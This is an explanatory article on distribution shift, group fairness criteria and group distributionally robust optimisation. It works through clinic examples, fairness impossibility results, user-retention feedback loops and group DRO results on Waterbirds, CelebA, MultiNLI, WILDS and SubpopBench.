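# Distribution shift, group disparities and the robustness of machine learning models

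## What distribution shift, group disparity and robustness mean

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as X-ray images labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy, the share of new examples it predicts correctly. A model with good average accuracy may still do much worse for some groups, such as older patients or speakers of a dialect. This is called a group disparity. Average accuracy may also fall when the model is used in a different hospital, year or country, because the new data differ from the training data. That difference is called a distribution shift, and a robust model is one that keeps performing well despite it. Fairness researchers have mostly studied group disparities, while robustness researchers have mostly studied distribution shifts, and the two fields sometimes use different terms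 for the same calculation.

### Four ways for the data to change

Developers train a model on source data. Target data come from the place or time where people use the model. X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome. P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome given the input, and P(X | Y) is how often each input occurs among people with a given outcome.

No method can help if there is no limit on how the target may differ from the source. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with a model that separates cats from dogs. If the correct label for every cat changed to "dog" but the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Researchers therefore assume that some aspect of the data stays the same, and the kinds of shift differ in which aspect that is.

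Suppose a clinic trains a model in summer to predict flu from a questionnaire about cough, temperature and so on. Nine in ten of its patients are under 65. Then a retirement home opens next door, and soon half of the patients are over 65. Within each age group, the symptoms and the risk of flu stay the same. This is a group-mix shift, which many papers call subpopulation shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats data as a mixture of fixed distributions, one per group, and in this kind of shift only the weights change. It separates group-mix shift from the harder case where the target domain is absent from the training data, such as a hospital that contributed no training images.

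Next, the clinic starts free walk-in hours, and people with mild symptoms who would once have stayed at home come in. This causes covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same, because a person with a given set of answers is still as likely to have flu as before.

Flu becomes more common in January but causes the same symptoms. The probability of flu, P(Y), rises while the probability of symptoms given flu status, P(X | Y), stays fixed, which is label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that a patient with a given symptom is then more likely to have flu. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. In summer, with 10 flu cases among 1,000 patients, 8 of the 107 who cough have flu, or about 7%. In January, with 200 cases per 1,000, 160 of the 240 who cough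 have it, or two thirds. A model trained on the summer patients will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in January patients who cough.

Finally, a new strain arrives that causes stomach pain and little coughing, or the health authority changes the test that defines a case. Either change alters the relation between input and outcome in a way that a change in the number of cases could not explain. The textbook calls changes in what a label means "concept shift" and gives diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example.

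The distinctions matter because each repair relies on one of these assumptions. Lipton and colleagues show that, under label shift, developers can estimate the new rate of illness without any new diagnoses. Suppose the clinic flags everyone who coughs, and that this is 24% of patients in January. If 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it cough, then the share with flu, q, satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24, so q is 20%. But if the new strain makes only 40% of flu patients cough, the rule flags 16% of the same patients and the same equation gives q as roughly 9%, less than half the true share, and the clinic could not detect the error from the unlabelled data.

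The four kinds also overlap. If the questionnaire asks for age, and the answers together determine the risk of flu, a change in the age mix is also a covariate shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it that way. Real changes also occur together, and the clinic may well have to deal with the retirement home and the flu season at the same time. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that combines them.

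### Measuring differences between groups

A group gap is the difference between two groups on a particular measure, which has to be stated because a model can have a gap on one measure and none on another. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Standard training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) minimises the average error, so a group that supplies a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) studies group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which instead minimises the error on the group where the model does worst.

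Accuracy doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model flags as ill, and the false-negative rate is the share of ill people whom it misses. Equalized odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires both rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, a cruder criterion, requires only that the model flag the same share of each group, regardless of who is ill. Calibration requires the probabilities a model gives to match how often people are ill, so about 75% of the people to whom it assigns a 75% risk should turn out to be ill. Calibration within groups requires this of each group separately.

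Equalized odds and calibration generally cannot both hold when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Suppose the clinic serves two districts, North and South, with 200 patients from each. Half of the North patients are ill, as are 40% of the South patients. The clinic's model assigns a 75% risk to everyone it flags and a 25% risk to everyone else.

| | Ill | Ill and flagged | Well | Well and flagged | Ill among the flagged | Ill among the unflagged |
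|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 75 (75%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| South, with equalized odds | 80 | 60 (75%) | 120 | 30 (25%) | 60 of 90 (67%) | 20 of 110 (18%) |
| South, with calibration | 80 | 45 (56%) | 120 | 15 (12.5%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |

With equal error rates, the "75%" is wrong for South. With correct probabilities in both districts, the model misses 44% of South's ill patients and only 25% of North's. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

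false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false-negative rate)

Here p is the share of people who are ill and v the share of flagged people who are ill. Fix v at 75% and the false-negative rate at 25% for both districts, and the false-positive rate comes out at 25% in North and 16.7% in South. It has to differ, because p does. (Equal v at a cut-off is strictly a separate criterion, predictive parity. It follows from calibration when a score has only two values, as here, but need not otherwise.)

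Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version. A risk score can be calibrated within each group and have the same average in both groups for positive cases, and likewise for negative cases, only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect. A score can nearly meet all these conditions only if the data nearly fit one of those two exceptions.

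Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, close to the 50% and 40% in the table.

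Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace such disputes back to educational and employment tests in the 1960s. They also extend the result, showing that whenever two groups' data differ, a model that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria will violate some other criterion. The theorem is strong partly because any difference in the data can count as a violation, including differences that few people would call unjust.

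The table's first two rows can also be read as one district in two successive years, with illness falling from 50% to 40%. That is a label shift, and under it the model's error rates stay the same but its calibration does not. This conflict between two fairness criteria is therefore the label-shift problem with "district" in place of "year". Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work this out for several kinds of difference between groups. If only the frequency of the outcome differs, a model that does not use group membership has equal error rates. If only the inputs differ, the best possible model has scores that mean the same in every group, but its error rates are in general unequal. A gap between groups therefore does not prove that the model was trained badly.

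### "Bias" and "robustness"

People use the word "bias" for several problems. One is under-representation, as when the clinic's records contain few patients over 65. Another is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The textbook describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men, and took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students. A classifier could have separated the two sets almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, without detecting any sign of the disease. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats rare attributes and spurious correlations as separate components of group-mix shift, though many datasets contain both.

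"Bias" can also mean wrong labels. If doctors test older patients less often, the records will show some of them as healthy when they have flu. The word can also mean unequal outcomes, such as fewer referrals for one group, whatever the cause. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses "representation bias" for unrepresentative samples and "measurement bias" for features or labels that are poor proxies. It adds "historical bias", where a model reproduces a state of the world that conflicts with the values the model should serve. These distinctions matter in practice because, for example, recruiting more older patients does not correct the wrong labels in their records.

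A claim that a model is robust should specify what it is robust to. A model may be robust to a new population, such as the patients of another hospital, to corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy images, or to adversarial attacks, in which somebody deliberately alters inputs, usually by a small amount, to make the model fail. Robustness of one kind is weak evidence of the others. Koh and colleagues cite image models that withstand corruption but still fail on photographs from another dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

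### What a change in group mix does to the average

For group-mix shift, the link between fairness and robustness is exact. In the clinic example, patients under 65 (group A) make up 90% of the data, and the model is 95% accurate for them. Patients over 65 (group B) make up the other 10%, and the model is 70% accurate for them. The average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. After the retirement home opens, the mix is 50/50 and the average falls ten points to 82.5%, although the model's accuracy within each group has not changed.

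Let s be the share of group B, and a and b the accuracies for A and B. Then

average = (1 − s) × a + s × b = a − s × (a − b)

and if only s changes,

change in average = −(change in s) × (a − b).

So the average moves by the gap times the change in share, here 25 points times 0.4. (The same holds for any measure that is an average over people. It does not hold for the share of flagged people who are ill, because the number of flagged people changes with the mix.)

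If the gap is zero, changing the mix of patients cannot change the average accuracy, so the model is fully protected against this one kind of shift. If there is a gap, the lowest possible average is the accuracy for the worst group, which here is 70% and occurs when every patient is over 65. Yang and colleagues show more generally that minimising the error under the worst possible mix is the same as minimising the error of the group with the highest error. But equal accuracy can mean a lower average. Before the retirement home opened, a model with 70% accuracy for both groups would have been 22.5 points less accurate than the model it replaced.

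The derivation holds a and b constant, so it fails when the data within a group change. Suppose that at the 50/50 clinic the new strain also lowers accuracy to 93% for A and 60% for B. The average is now 76.5%, and the rule predicts only ten of the sixteen lost points. A zero gap in the source data does not prevent this problem. If a model was 90% accurate for both groups but the strain gives older patients no fever, its accuracy for them may drop to 75%, creating a 15-point gap. Liu and colleagues mention recent work on this weakness in group DRO, which can perform poorly when a small group's few training examples differ from the members of that group encountered later.

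Coarse groups cause the same problem. A model might be 95% accurate for younger patients and 70% accurate for older ones, regardless of sex. If older patients make up a fifth of each sex, its accuracy is 90% for both men and women. If their share rises to half, accuracy falls to 82.5% for both. The gap between the sexes stays at zero, but this doesn't prevent the drop, because the change is in the patients' ages.

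### Identity, common cause, conflict and independence

In the arithmetic above, the fairness problem and the robustness problem are the same problem. This requires that the shift change only the mix of groups, and that those groups be the ones we want to treat fairly. Yang and colleagues note that the worst-group objective is then identical to minimax fairness, which aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Liu and colleagues extend the claim to spurious correlations. A feature that has the same relation to the outcome in every hospital satisfies the same equation as a score that means the same for every group, with hospitals in place of groups. The definitions are identical, but training methods may still fail to satisfy them, and Liu and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy often remains below the average.

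Two failures can also be related more weakly, by sharing a cause. A blood test that has in fact learned to recognise students will fail on older healthy men and in any clinic whose patients are not students. Better control samples would help with both. But the failures are distinct, and fixing one, for example by setting separate thresholds for older men, could leave the other in place.

Improving fairness can also harm robustness, and improving robustness can harm fairness. When the clinic recalibrates its model for South, error rates are no longer equal between the districts. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training a model to withstand deliberately altered inputs increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds.

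Rivas and Frank's own experiment is closer to independence. They trained two small models to predict from US census records whether a person earns over $50,000, and measured the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. With standard training, an attack on the inputs widened this gap by 4.9 points in one model and 5.6 in the other. Adversarial training, which uses altered inputs as training examples, cut that growth to 0.7 and 0.6 points. It barely changed the gap on unaltered data, which was 18.5 points compared with 19.0 under standard training in one model, and 18.3 compared with 18.6 in the other. To halve the gap under attack, they had to add a separate constraint on it during training, which lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) by three to five points.

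## Training for the worst-served group in text, bird and face data

In the clinic example, the mix of patients changed because a retirement home opened next door. The model can also change the mix. If a speech recogniser often misunderstands one accent, some people with that accent will stop using it, and the company will have fewer recordings of the accent when it next retrains the model. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when this becomes a loop, in which a group gap causes a group-mix shift that then widens the gap.

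### How a gap changes the training data

Hashimoto and colleagues model the users in rounds. In each round a company trains a model on data from its current users, the users experience some level of loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are), and some of them leave. For each group,

users in the next round = current users × ν(R) + b

Here R is the group's average loss, b is the number of newcomers, and the retention function ν gives the share of users who stay at that loss. The main assumption is that fewer users stay when the loss is higher. A simple choice is ν = 1 − R, where R is the error rate, so a tenth of a group leaves if the model gets a tenth of its queries wrong.

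This alone makes group sizes diverge, even if the company never retrains the model. A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users and a group with a 20% error rate at 5,000. Retraining then widens the gap, because standard training weights each group by its share of the data.

Equal losses at the start do not prevent this. In the paper's simplest example, half of the users sit at −1 on a number line and half at +1. The model outputs a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance to it. Standard training picks the mean, 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the group at +1 grows by chance to 51%, the mean moves to 0.02, and the losses become 0.96 for the larger group and 1.04 for the smaller one. With a retention rate of ν = e^(−R), 38.3% of the larger group stay, compared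 with 35.3% of the smaller. Both groups then gain the same number of new users, just enough to have kept a 50/50 population steady, and the larger group's share rises to 51.1%. Its lead has grown by about a tenth in one round, and it keeps growing until the output is almost exactly +1.

Whether a small lead grows or shrinks depends on how much a change in the mix helps one group at the other's expense, and on how strongly users react to their losses. For k groups of equal size and equal loss, a sufficient condition for instability is

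ρ > k × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

where ρ measures the trade-off between the groups and ν′ is the slope of the retention function. In the example ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the fair starting point is unstable. If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, standard training picks the median, and a 51% majority pulls the median all the way to its own position. No retention function can make that stable.

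Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two groups of equal size. One straight boundary worked well for both, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Under standard training, accuracy started out high and similar for both groups, but in most runs one group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

These examples all assume a strong trade-off between groups. If a model is flexible enough to serve both groups well whatever the mix, ρ is close to zero and the condition does not hold. The examples also assume that users have no other service to switch to. Dean and Curmei (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, studied users who can choose among several services, and found that repeated retraining then leads to better outcomes than with a single service. In the stable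 states, each group of users settles on one service. But Hashimoto's equation also assumes a fixed number of newcomers, which may be too optimistic. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a version in which existing users influence who joins, and a balanced population can end up with very few members of the group that finds the content less interesting. All of this evidence comes from mathematical models of users and does not show how often the loop occurs in real products.

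### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Companies often do not know their users' accents or ethnicity, so they cannot measure the loss of each group. Hashimoto and colleagues looked for a way to protect every group above a minimum size without knowing who belongs to it. They used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Their set contains every distribution Q within a certain distance of the training distribution P, where

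distance = average over P of (Q(z)/P(z) − 1)²

and z stands for a user's query.

Suppose a group supplies 20% of the data. A query can be at most five times as common within the group as in the data as a whole, so the squared term is at most (5 − 1)² = 16. In general, the distribution of a group with share α lies within a distance of (1/α − 1)². If developers set the limit at this value for the smallest group they want to protect, the set includes the distribution of every group at least that large. Developers who reduce the worst-case loss over the set therefore reduce an upper bound on the loss of each of these groups.

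In practice this needs only a small change to training. Developers choose a threshold, ignore all examples whose loss is below it, and minimise the square of the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 count as 0, 0.04 and 1. A badly served group has many examples above the threshold, so it has a large influence on training. In the two-group simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%, and a group that had shrunk to 1% of the data still got about 75%. The paper also proves that no group's share falls below the minimum if the worst-case loss stays below a certain level in every round. That level depends on the retention function, which a company will rarely know.

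The method cannot distinguish a badly served group from any other collection of hard examples. Mislabelled data and sabotage also produce high losses. If losses vary a lot within groups, training may concentrate on a few high-loss users from a group that the model serves well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions because the people it protects may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

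They then tested the method on an autocomplete system. They used 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, and trained simple models that predict the next word from the previous one. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets, and for each mix they trained one model in the standard way and one with DRO. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of these ten systems. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing.

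From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated that DRO raised median satisfaction among minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English users, who ended up less satisfied than the minority-dialect users. The workers' comments suggested that they valued correct guesses of slang words more than correct guesses of common ones, so the training loss did not quite measure what users cared about.

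But the researchers simulated the later rounds by putting the workers' answers into the equation above, so nobody actually left a service. They also assigned each worker a dialect to type in, regardless of how the worker normally wrote. The experiment is decent evidence that the training method affects satisfaction, but much weaker evidence that the loop happens.

### Why the worst mix and the worst group give the same objective

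Sagawa and Hashimoto, with Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, studied the case where developers do know the groups in the training data. Protecting a model against every distribution within some distance can make it too pessimistic, because many of those distributions are implausible. Group DRO considers only mixtures of the known groups.

Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the losses of the groups, and q₁, q₂ and so on their shares in the target data. The average loss is q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …, and the shares sum to 1. A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the worst mix, as in the clinic, consists entirely of the worst-served group:

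highest average loss over all possible mixes = loss of the worst group.

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the average loss is 0.6 in a 50/50 mix and 0.92 in a 10/90 mix, and it reaches its maximum of 1.0 when all the data comes from the second group. Training for robustness to any change in the mix is therefore the same task as minimax fairness, which minimizes the loss of the worst-served group. Hashimoto and colleagues connect this kind of fairness to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. They note that critics consider Rawls's principle extremely risk-averse, and they do not try to settle the debate.

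*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) covers changes in the mix of groups that are less extreme than the worst case. For any number of groups, the average loss changes by at most the share of the data that moves between groups times the difference between the highest and lowest group losses. The change equals this product when there are two groups, as in the clinic, but can be smaller when there are more. If three groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and 10% of the population moves from the first to the second, the limit is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, but the average rises by only 0.01.

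The worst-served group can change as a model trains, so a method that trains for that group has to keep track of which one it is. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, but this was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and Hashimoto instead give each group a weight. At each step, their algorithm multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × loss), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model, weighting each example by its group's weight.

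For example, two groups might each have a weight of 0.5, with losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36, which rescale to 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the next step would give 0.17 and 0.83. Normally the second group's loss will fall because its errors count for more in training, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the training time.

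### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and Hashimoto tested group DRO on three datasets. In each, the groups combine the label with an attribute spuriously correlated with it.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and just 56 waterbirds on land.

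CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Its 162,770 training images include 22,880 of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men. A model that labelled every man as not blond would be correct on 98% of the images of men.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never", so a model can guess the answer from these words alone. In the smallest of the six groups, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

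The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Early" means training stopped after one pass through the images, or three passes through the sentences, instead of continuing until the model fitted the training data almost perfectly.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
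| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Standard, early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO alone did not improve accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, blond men. Like standard training, it produced a network that classified almost every training image correctly, including those of blond men. The loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had no high-loss group to give more weight. But the network had partly memorised the training images of blond men, and it often misclassified new ones.

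Stopping early prevents this memorisation. The model then has to make some errors, and the training method determines which group they fall on. Standard training concentrates them in the small group, so its worst-group accuracy on the images dropped even further. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values had a similar effect, and group DRO with this penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% in Waterbirds and 86.7% in CelebA. Neither the penalty nor early stopping helped the worst image groups under standard training, so the gain comes from combining either one with group DRO.

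Small groups remain harder to learn from. With the strong penalty, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, the value that worked best, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

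Later researchers have found the same pattern. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reran group DRO on CelebA and reported worst-group accuracy of 42.0% with the usual weak penalty and 85.4% with a strong one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to classifiers after ordinary training. Their losses were often already so low that further training changed little, though group DRO still helped on most datasets.

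Group DRO with early stopping had lower average accuracy than standard training to the end, by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI. These averages weight each group by its share of the source data, and blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA. A fairly modest shift would reverse the CelebA result. If blond men's share rose above about 7% and the other three groups kept their proportions relative to one another, the group DRO model would have the higher average accuracy (assuming that blond men are the worst group for both models).

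Group DRO also improved fairness. In CelebA, for men and women alike, accuracy on blond people is the share whom the model recognises as blond, and accuracy on non-blond people is one minus the false-positive rate. Equal accuracy in all four groups would therefore satisfy equalized odds. Group DRO does not require equality, but with the worst group at 88.3%, no two groups can differ by more than 11.7 points. Under standard training, the best and worst groups differed by more than 50 points.

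These experiments are from 2019, and developers now often use vision-language models, which learn from huge sets of captioned images and can classify new pictures without further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models on CelebA. The best reached 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as group DRO in 2019. In 16 of 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse on this measure. Waterbirds is harder for vision-language models. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 31.5% for OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and 70.6% for the much newer Qwen3-VL, even though Qwen3-VL was told to ignore the background.

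### Wrong groups, missing groups and groups that change

The equality between the worst mix and the worst group holds only for mixtures of the groups in the training data, but the method can still help when those groups are not exactly right. Sagawa and Hashimoto repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the algorithm labels for who was male. They instead supplied labels for lipstick, which is related to being male, and for four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the correct groups and 37.8% under standard training.

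Kim and colleagues use no group labels. They work with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of data, which classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled rows. In a simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the labelled rows and two small ones 10%. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was only 31% on the worst. For a typical row from a small group, 23% of the model's attention went to labelled rows from the same group. The researchers estimated the groups by clustering the model's internal representations, then used group DRO to retrain 0.016% of its parameters. The share of attention going to the same group rose to 56%, and worst-group accuracy improved.

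Group DRO does much worse if a group is missing from the training data. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, 5% of the Waterbirds training set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below the 33.4% of standard training. A group without examples has no loss, so its weight cannot grow. In the remaining images, the background predicts the label perfectly.

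More recent methods get around this by adding knowledge missing from the training set. Roder and Schweighofer automatically cut out the birds and paste them onto backgrounds from other images, which recreates the missing combinations. They reached 92.2% accuracy on the worst group. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) also passed 90% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, using synthetic images to separate objects from backgrounds in a model's representations. Both methods require someone to know in advance that the background should not matter.

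Finally, the data within a group may change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this by changing how the smallest groups are split between training and test data. In its version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wear glasses, and all of those in the test data do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. Its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the failure.

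Their remedy is a larger set of distributions, which they call a hierarchical ambiguity set. The groups' shares can take any value, as in group DRO, and each group's distribution can also shift by a limited distance. They measure this distance in the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer. At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's representation to increase the loss, within the limit, and then updates the group weights and the model. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group, because small samples represent a group less reliably. In Waterbirds, the representations of the 56 waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of the 3,498 landbirds on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*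 (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar combination for financial data.

On the altered CelebA, the hierarchical method reached 72.1% on the worst group, 12 points better than group DRO but 18 points below the method's own result on the original data. The method protects only against changes within a limited distance, and the change involving glasses was apparently larger than that.

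For the Waterbirds version of the test, Jo and colleagues used only waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training images of waterbirds on land, and only seabirds, such as gulls, in the test images. This change of species lowered group DRO's worst-group score by 2.4 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The drop was not apparent at first because group DRO had scored 90.6% on the original dataset, which mislabels three species of landbird, among them the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. The altered version does not have this error, and correcting it in the original split raised the score there by 3.5 points, to 94.1%.

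## A benchmark of twenty training methods on twelve datasets

Unlike many datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI all contain a feature that is strongly correlated with the label. Two benchmarks tested whether group DRO and similar methods also work on other datasets. WILDS compared four training methods on its ten datasets, whose shifts include new hospitals and later satellite images. SubpopBench (Yang et al., 2023) compared twenty methods on twelve datasets in which the mix of groups changes.

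In WILDS, Koh and colleagues had to separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the target data. A model trained to find wheat heads in European photographs may do badly in North America simply because wheat grows more densely there. They trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the target images, and tested both models on the rest. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the shift lowered the score by 13.7 points.

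One WILDS dataset, CivilComments, involves only a change in group mix. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups combine the label with an identity that the comment mentions, such as Muslim or female. Standard training was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% on the worst group, which group DRO raised to 70.0%. On each of the other nine datasets, group DRO did worse than standard training. (WILDS leaves out datasets where a shift did little damage, so it does not show how often shifts are harmful.)

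### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues describe an input x as a set of core features, which indicate the label everywhere, plus attributes such as the background of a photo or a person's sex. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = P(core | y)/P(core) × P(attributes | y, core)/P(attributes | core) × P(y)

They assume that the first factor stays the same, so a shift acts through the other two. In CelebA, for example, men make up about 42% of the people but only 6% of the blond people. If we ignore the core features, the middle factor for "blond" in a photo of a man is 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. A model that learns this will need much stronger evidence from the hair before it labels a man as blond.

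| Kind of shift | Training data | Measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label | Normalised mutual information (1 = perfect correlation) | Waterbirds 0.67, CelebA 0.11 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | Normalised entropy of the attributes (1 = all equally common) | MultiNLI 0.37, CelebA 0.98 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | Normalised entropy of the labels | CheXpert 0.47, MIMIC-CXR 0.97 |
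| Unseen attributes | Some attributes are missing, at least for certain labels | Whether any test group has no training examples | NICO++ yes, CelebA no |

Entropy H is the sum of p × log(1/p) over all possible values, where p is the share of each value. Dividing H by the log of the number of values normalises it. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, one label covers 90% of the images and the other 10%, so the normalised entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47. A 60/40 split, as in MIMIC-CXR, gives 0.97. Mutual information I measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, and its normalised version is 2I/(H(attribute) + H(label)).

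Most of the datasets combine several kinds of shift. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation and both kinds of imbalance. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 classes of object in six settings, such as grass or water, and some combinations of object and setting are missing from the training data.

### Results without group labels

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and repeated the training three times. They trained over 10,000 models in total. Their main comparison withheld the attributes from both training and validation. Methods designed for groups therefore used the classes instead, so "group DRO" here minimises the error on the worst class and treats blond men and blond women in CelebA as one group.

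The mean worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for the best method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a network. The table shows seven of the twelve datasets.

| Dataset | Shift | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
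| CheXpert | Both imbalances | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen backgrounds | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| NICO++ | Unseen combinations, both imbalances | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 |

The methods helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance. They made little difference under attribute imbalance, and they had no effect or made results worse when attributes were unseen. DFR's three-point lead on NICO++ is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

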